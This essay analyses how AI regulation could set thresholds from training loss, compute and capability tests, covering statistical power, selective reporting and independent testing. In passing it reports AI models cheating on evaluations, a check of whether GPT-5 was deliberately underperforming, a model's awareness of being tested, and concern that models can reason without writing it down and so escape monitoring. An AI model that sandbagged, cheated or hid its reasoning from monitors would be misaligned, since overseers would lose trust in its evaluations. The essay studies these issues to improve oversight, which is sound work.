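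Evaluators can compare models with different tokenizers by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. Choosing the text is harder. Developers may train on a public text, deliberately or not, and a text that belongs to one company may resemble that company's training data. An outside body could keep a text secret and run every company's pretrained models on it, but companies would have to give that body access to models they rarely show anyone.

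Comparisons within one company have a similar weakness. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for the change.

### How a developer could stay above the limit

A limit on training loss gives developers a reason to make their models look worse. Kaplan lists several ways to do this without hurting the finished product, according to 机器之心. A developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, train partly towards another objective, or let the format of the test text diverge from that of the training text. Customers don't choose a model for its pretraining loss, so raising it does the developer almost no harm. To lower a model's score on a capability index, a developer would have to either sell a worse product or misreport the results, which auditors are more likely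 to catch.

Davidmanheim thinks training loss is harder to manipulate than most plausible alternatives, but agrees that a developer could easily sabotage it on a particular dataset. Developers can manipulate capability scores too, and those scores depend on who runs the tests. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on Anthropic's index and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, but Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's model in the public one.

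A cap on pretraining alone could also lead companies that comply with it to start from smaller models and use much more reinforcement learning. Kaplan argues that this may be more dangerous, because heavy optimisation amplifies any mistake in the rewards. He cites four recent Claude models whose misalignment scores improved from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. This is weak evidence because it covers only four models from one company, and Kaplan calls it preliminary, partly because the largest model showed the most awareness of being tested.

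OpenAI worries about the opposite risk, that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts that this happens but expects the monitoring models to improve too. The evidence does not yet show which risk is greater.

### The acceleration in OpenAI's loss

Loss and capability trends have also diverged. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published figures for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. According to Techkoll, other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times. METR saw no matching break in the capability indices.

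The indices had sped up earlier, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score began growing 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A trigger based on acceleration would therefore have gone off in 2024 if it tracked the indices, but not until 2026 if it tracked loss.

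Some of the 2026 change may be OpenAI catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. Anthropic's figures are consistent with a milder change. Its loss fell by about 0.020 a year from March 2023 to April 2026, and then about twice as fast until November if its unreleased models are included. METR also found Anthropic's acceleration less clear than OpenAI's.

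How soon models reach any limit depends on the pace of progress. At the recent rate, OpenAI's unreleased model, at 0.732, is about two and a half months from 0.70 and four months from 0.68. At the earlier rate, it is about a year and a half from 0.70 and nearly two and a half years from 0.68. Setting the limit at the top or the bottom of Pachocki's narrow window could therefore shift the date by seven weeks at the recent rate or eleven months at the earlier one.

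### Compute first, capability second

A two-stage trigger uses compute to decide which models to test and capability to decide which ones are subject to duties. It is attractive because it reduces the cost of testing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes tests in which novices carry out key steps of a simulated biological attack with and without a model's help, and nobody can run such a study on every new model.

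The first stage can only remove models, so a dangerous model that falls below the compute line escapes however good the capability test is. Suppose developers release 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous, and the test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. The number of dangerous models above each compute line is invented, but the pattern is general:

| Compute needed for a test | Models tested | Dangerous models tested | Dangerous models caught, on average | False alarms, on average |
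|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 10²⁵ | 40 | 9 | 8.1 | 3.1 |
| 10²⁶ | 10 | 4 | 3.6 | 0.6 |

If the compute threshold were 10²⁶, even a perfect capability test would miss six dangerous models, because they would fall below the threshold and never be tested. The threshold can be set low because a mistake at this stage usually leads to only one unnecessary test. For the same reason, a regulator can settle compute ties by testing every model that might be above the threshold. Given the error the EU permits, that means every model with a reported figure of at least 7.7 × 10²⁴.

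The EU's law uses both measures, but crossing 10²⁵ operations brings the full duties at once. A true two-stage rule would be lighter on large but weak models. It would also start some duties later, which is a disadvantage if the danger arises during training. A developer knows its planned compute before training begins, its loss once pretraining is under way, and its model's full capabilities only near the end, so protection against theft of the model has to depend on compute or loss.

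A compute threshold can miss small models that are highly capable because of efficiency gains or training from a stronger "teacher" model. A regulator could therefore also test any model that has a low training loss, a high score on a general capability index, or a teacher that is itself above the threshold. Kaplan similarly wants to keep loss as an early warning alongside the other measures he recommends.

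For a decision about testing, a warning from any one measure should be enough. If three independent measures each have a 5% false-alarm rate, acting on any one warning gives a false alarm about 14% of the time, while requiring all three almost never does. But if all three are required, a developer can avoid the trigger by manipulating whichever measure is easiest to change, and raising a model's loss is easy.

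Ties still occur at the second stage, when models flagged by the compute screen are tested for capability. A model that scores close to the capability threshold is as hard to classify as it would be without the screen, but the regulator has fewer models to examine and can devote more resources to each.

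## Can more testing settle a tie?

More testing can separate two models that differ in capability, but detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many tasks. More testing does not remove errors that affect every task, such as those from weak agent software. A developer that benefits from a tie has little reason to pay for a better test, so a rule has to specify how precise the test must be and what happens if it falls short.

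### How many tasks does it take?

Suppose two models would solve 80% and 79% of the tasks in a very large pool, and a regulator wants a test with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding that difference statistically significant.

The measured gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. Random error puts it more than 0.84 standard errors below the true gap 20% of the time. The true gap therefore has to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors for the test to have 80% power. If the true gap is 1 point, the standard error can be at most 1/2.80 = 0.357 points.

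If the two scores are independent, each contributes a variance of about 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 per task, so the standard error of the gap is √(0.32/*n*). Setting this equal to 0.00357 gives *n* = 0.32/0.00357², or about 25,000 tasks for each model.

If both models take the same tasks, only their disagreements matter. Each disagreement counts as +1 or −1, and every other task counts as 0. With disagreements on 8% of tasks, the variance per task is about 0.08, and *n* = 0.08/0.00357², or about 6,300. (The earlier example of 40 disagreements in 500 tasks has the same rate.)

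| True gap (points) | Two models, independent scores | Two models, same tasks | One model near a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100,000 | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| 1 | 25,000 | 6,300 | 12,600 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 1,600 | 3,100 |
| 3 | 2,800 | 700 | 1,400 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 250 | 500 |

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks. When models are compared on the same 500 tasks, a statistical test has at least an 80% chance of detecting a true gap only if that gap is about 3.5 points or more. The leaders on SWE-bench Verified were 0.4 points ahead of the third entry.

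The winner's curse, which inflates the top score, shrinks equally slowly as tasks are added. Xu and colleagues give a rule in which the number of tasks needed to keep this inflation below a chosen level rises with the inverse square of that level. Cutting the inflation on SWE-bench Verified from 0.9 points to 0.3 would take nine times as many tasks, or 4,500.

If two models are truly equal, no number of tasks will show which is better. But enough tasks can show that the new model is not worse by more than a set margin, which is all that a rule with an equivalence margin requires. With a one-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power, this takes about 4,900 shared tasks for a margin of 1 point and about 550 for a margin of 3 points.

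Running the same tasks again is cheaper than writing new ones but helps less. For GPT-5 on the medium-length tasks described earlier, six runs per task would reduce the variance of its score by about 28% compared with one run, and unlimited runs would reduce it by only about a third.

### When 500 tasks count as fewer

The table assumes that task results are independent. If tasks come in groups of *m*, and results within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, the effective number of tasks is the actual number divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. For example, 500 tasks in groups of five with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 167 independent tasks.

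When METR (2026) described its analysis in March, its time-horizon suite had about 230 tasks in roughly 80 families, an average of 2.9 per family. With the same correlation, they would count as about 119 independent tasks. METR gives each task in a large family less weight, and it calculates confidence intervals by resampling families as well as individual tasks. On DROP, the reading benchmark from the first section, accounting for groups of questions about the same passage tripled the standard error, the same effect as losing almost nine-tenths of the questions. Adding questions about new passages would help much more than adding questions about the old ones.

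The usual formula for the standard error also becomes unreliable on small tests. A model that truly solves 98% of tasks has a 36% chance of solving all 50 in a test. The formula then gives a standard error of zero and an interval containing only 100%, which excludes the true rate. If the model fails one task, the interval runs from 94% to 102%. A rule that allows small tests should require an exact method based on the binomial distribution, which gives an interval of 93% to 100% for a perfect score on 50 tasks.

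### Checking the results before the test is over

A tester can save money by checking the results as they arrive and stopping once they look clear. But an ordinary 5% significance test is designed for a single check. Each additional check gives luck another chance to produce a significant result, so a tester who stops at the first significant result will often have stopped because of luck.

*Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) measured the effect of checking results repeatedly by simulating six equally good models on 2,000 questions. Standard ranking methods made at least one false statement in 3 to 4% of runs when the tester checked the results once, and in 30 to 51% when the tester checked 200 times. The paper's own method did so in only 1.6%.

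Their method treats the evidence as a series of bets. Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and stakes a quarter of it on model A before each task:

1. If only A solves the task, the gambler's money grows by 25%.
2. If only B solves it, the money shrinks by 25%.
3. If both solve it or both fail, the money stays the same.

If A is no better than B, the bets are at best fair, and the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20 units, however long the test runs. The tester can therefore check after every task and stop at any time. The full method averages five gamblers with stakes between 3% and 50%, because the best stake depends on the gap between A and B, which the tester doesn't know.

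With two models, the average has to reach about 40 units, because either model could turn out to be better. After 40 disagreements, A would need to lead by about 30 to 10. An ordinary test with one planned look needs only 27 to 13, so a test that can stop early requires a larger lead.

With more models, the method starts with every possible ordering, including ties. There are 13 for three models and 545,835 for eight. It discards an ordering once the gamblers betting against it have an average of 20 units, and reports only what is true in every remaining ordering. For long leaderboards, it uses faster calculations that don't list every ordering.

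Khosravi and Huo applied this to 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using results released by January 2024. For the top 20, they counted how many of the differences on the full benchmark the method could confirm:

| Benchmark | Differences confirmed halfway | Confirmed at the end | Average number of tiers halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50% | 99% | 3.0 |
| HellaSwag | 49% | 96% | 3.2 |
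| GSM8K | 22% | 96% | 2.9 |
| WinoGrande | 2% | 85% | 2.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0% | 82% | 1.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 17% | 82% | 2.0 |

After about 7,000 of the roughly 14,000 questions in MMLU, an exam benchmark, the method could still sort the top 20 models into only about three tiers. At that point it could confirm 86% of the differences across all 395 models, because most of them had scores that were far apart.

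The figures for the end of the test are less impressive than they look because they concern only the order of the models on that benchmark. Once every model has answered every question, a lead of a single question is a real difference there, but the leading model might easily lose it on new questions. Khosravi and Huo also have a version for questions drawn from a larger pool, which is closer to what a capability trigger needs, but it does not account for how few questions remain.

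The savings are more useful for a rule about the top three models, because the tester can drop each model as soon as its status is clear. Settling which of the 395 models were in the top three on MMLU took only 6.2% of the full evaluation. When only the top 20 models were compared, it took 31%, since a larger share of them were close to third place.

The method requires the tester to fix the list of models in advance and ask the questions in random order. It does not cover models that arrive during the test, so a regulator would need a cut-off date for each round.

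### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games with no instructions. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the model scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Adding games would make each score more precise but would not close the gap between them.

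ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference between the setups. In the standard one, the model carries forward notes that it chooses to keep. The adapted one also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work. The setting for how much the model reasons also matters. For GPT-6 Astra, the September 2026 model, the scores and approximate costs were:

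| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, adapted setup | Cost, standard setup | Cost, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

GPT-6 Astra scores below an 80% threshold in every row on the standard setup and above it in every row on the adapted one. On the standard setup alone, changing the reasoning effort moves the score by 24 points. More effort cost less because the model finished the games in fewer actions.

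OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the score as 99.9%. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) credits the result to the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. The standard and adapted setups both give valid scores, but the standard one is useful for comparing models under the same conditions. If customers can use the adapted setup's memory features, its score is a better guide to what they can get the model to do.

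A rule about danger should use the strongest setup that users could realistically build. Under a relative trigger, every developer should have the same chance to adapt the setup, or the ranking may reflect the setups rather than the models. If the tester tries several setups and keeps the highest score, some of that score will be luck, so the tester should confirm it on new tasks.

### When the test is too easy

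Adding questions of the same difficulty is an inefficient way to separate models that already answer almost every question correctly. In the earlier example from Epoch's index, two leading models should score 98.0% and 98.7% on ARC-AGI. Separating them with independent scores and 80% power would take more than 5,000 tasks. If the benchmark had the same slope but a difficulty midway between the two models' capabilities, they would score about 45% and 55%, and 360 tasks would be enough.

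METR's experience supports adding harder tasks. In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. If all tasks had been equally informative, adding 34% more would have narrowed the confidence intervals by about 14%. METR got significantly narrower intervals for recent models because long tasks are the ones that separate strong models.

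Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had almost reached the top of the expanded suite. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that capability levels in that range had become very hard to tell apart. Very long tasks were scarce, and their human completion times were more often guesses.

The method of analysis matters more when so few tasks are difficult. METR fits a curve that assumes strong models almost never fail very short tasks. They sometimes do, and those failures flatten the curve and extend it further into long tasks. A model could therefore get a lower score by doing better on short tasks. When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

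Leaving out the public tasks, which were 15% of the total, reduced METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mostly because the model did especially well on a few public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. An eight-hour threshold would have covered the model under METR's main analysis but not under this one, although both analyses were reasonable. METR still considered the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

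In November 2026, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in its original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In the same update, Kinniment and colleagues still reported that capabilities were getting harder to measure. Hard tasks are also expensive to write and calibrate. Having two specialists each attempt 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and, at $200 an hour, cost $640,000, excluding the cost of testing models.

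Some important abilities also can't be tested with tasks that have checkable answers. The update included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored them, according to Newsroom America. The staff judged none of the designs useful, so the result was clear. Once models produce designs of middling quality, the result will depend partly on who scores them, and scoring more designs won't reduce an error that all the scorers share.

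### When an unclear result pays

A rule that applies only to models shown to be above the threshold rewards weak testing, and the effect can be large. Suppose the threshold is 80% and the rule requires 95% confidence, using a one-sided test. A model that truly solves 84% of tasks should be covered, but it will often escape on a small test. If the developer instead has to show that its model is below 80%, a small test works against it, as a model with a true score of 76% shows:

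| Tasks in the test | Chance that the 84% model escapes if the regulator must show it is above 80% | Chance that the 76% model is exempt if the developer must show it is below 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71% | 24% |
| 500 | 21% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 91% |
| 2,000 | Under 0.1% | 99.5% |

Under the first rule, the developer of the 84% model does best by running 100 tasks, while under the second rule, the developer of the 76% model has a good reason to pay for 1,000.

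Retakes give a developer another way to escape the trigger. If a model has a 20% chance of a favourable result on each test, its chance of five unfavourable results in a row is 0.8⁵, or 33%. The developer therefore has a 67% chance of getting at least one favourable result in five independent tries, and an 89% chance in ten.

Retakes help the regulator if the developer must report every result. Suppose the threshold is 50 and the standard error is 4 points. A model with a true score of 53.4 has about a 20% chance of scoring below 50 on one test. The average of five independent tests has a standard error of only 1.8 points, so its chance of being below 50 is about 3%. If the developer could instead report only the lowest of the five scores, the chance of a reported score below 50 would be about 67%.

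Selective reporting has affected public leaderboards too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a few large developers test many unreleased variants privately and choose which scores to publish. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. Arena's operators replied that developers were free to submit different numbers of models, and that publishing scores for models nobody could use made little sense.

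If 27 variants are equally good and each score has a standard error of 3 points, the highest score will be about 6 points too high on average, by luck. Real variants also differ, so a developer can pick the one whose style voters like most. Statistical corrections for leaderboards have improved since 2025, but the method of Xu and colleagues uses only the entries in its data, which exclude withdrawn variants. A new round of votes on the released model would remove the luck but would not show whether the developer had tuned the model to the voters.

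When a high score brings duties, developers have the opposite incentive. They could test 27 variants or setups and submit the lowest result.

### Minimum precision and a fixed plan

The simplest protection is to require enough precision to detect the smallest difference that matters under the rule. If the equivalence margin is 3 points, the models in the first table would need about 700 shared tasks, and more if the tasks are related. The requirement should specify the standard error as well as the number of tasks, because a developer could otherwise meet it by adding hundreds of near-copies of existing tasks.

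A test plan written before anyone sees the results can cover the remaining choices. It should name the tasks, agent software, reasoning effort, number of attempts, method of analysis and conditions for stopping early. METR offers a useful model. It says its staff choose the agent software and fix spurious failures on a small development set, then run the final test on separate tasks. This lets them look for a good setup without tuning it to the final test.

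The plan also needs a procedure for correcting mistakes. METR often restarts runs because its systems break or a task needs fixing, and it checks whether models cheated. In March 2026, it corrected an error in its statistical model that had raised recent time horizons by as much as a quarter. ARC Prize revised five metrics after the GPT-6 Astra launch, according to Constantin. Testers should be allowed to correct known errors, but they should record the reason for each restart before looking at the score, apply corrections to every model, and publish the results with and without a correction if it changes who is covered.

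A report of all runs should include abandoned runs and private variants. This requirement is harder to enforce when the developer has the test, because the developer can try the tasks informally and start the official record only after seeing a result it likes. Keeping the tasks secret helps, and so does having an outside body run them.

### An independent tester and a default

An outside tester has less reason to want a particular result, but it still depends on the developer for access and information. In its summer 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. An automated review of the model's reasoning also helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming, and caught many cases of cheating.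 These checks address errors that a larger test would not fix.

Outsiders cannot always check an independent tester's result. In its November assessment, METR could share its main conclusions but not most of the evidence behind them. If a result is close to a threshold, a second tester with the same access as the first would give the public more assurance than a longer report with the same redactions.

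Outside testers also have limited time. METR does not cover every notable model, and its list of recent models without time-horizon estimates has included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. One METR evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and typically takes at least one to two weeks, so it could use up all of Anthropic's 14-day waiting period. A regulator could start the waiting period only when the tester gets access, or keep precautions in place until the test is finished.

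The rule needs a default for missing or weak evidence. The default should usually go against whoever controls the evidence, which for an unreleased model is almost always the developer. If the developer refuses access, hides test runs or submits results below the minimum precision, the rule should treat the model as covered until better evidence arrives. Without this default, the other remedies are hard to enforce, because a developer could leave an unwelcome test unfinished.

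The default should not punish a developer for a delay the tester caused. The default fits temporary precautions better than fines or permanent restrictions, for the same reasons that determine which side of the threshold a guard band goes on.

### The cost to small developers

These requirements could be expensive for a small developer. The eight GPT-6 Astra tests described above cost more than $225,000 in total, for one model on one benchmark. A company with $500 million in revenue can easily afford that, but a start-up or university group may not be able to. A rule that treats untested models as covered could impose duties on weak models because their developers can't afford to test them.

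Early stopping removes much of this burden, because models far from the threshold need very little testing. For an 80% threshold, the number of tasks needed to show that a model is below the line, with 95% confidence and 80% power, is about:

| True score | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 40 |
| 70% | 130 |
| 76% | 700 |
| 79% | 10,300 |

These figures are for a test whose length is fixed in advance. A test that the tester can stop at any time would need to be somewhat longer. Small developers with weak models would still benefit, because they could take a short test and be exempt. Only developers whose models are close to the threshold would face high testing costs.

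The rule could let a small developer with a borderline model accept the duty without paying for a test. This is sensible if the duty costs less than the test, as writing a safety report might. If the duty is expensive, a public body could pay for the test or spread its cost among developers according to revenue. A developer's size should affect who pays for the test but not how precise it must be, because a dangerous model from a small company is no safer than one from a large company.
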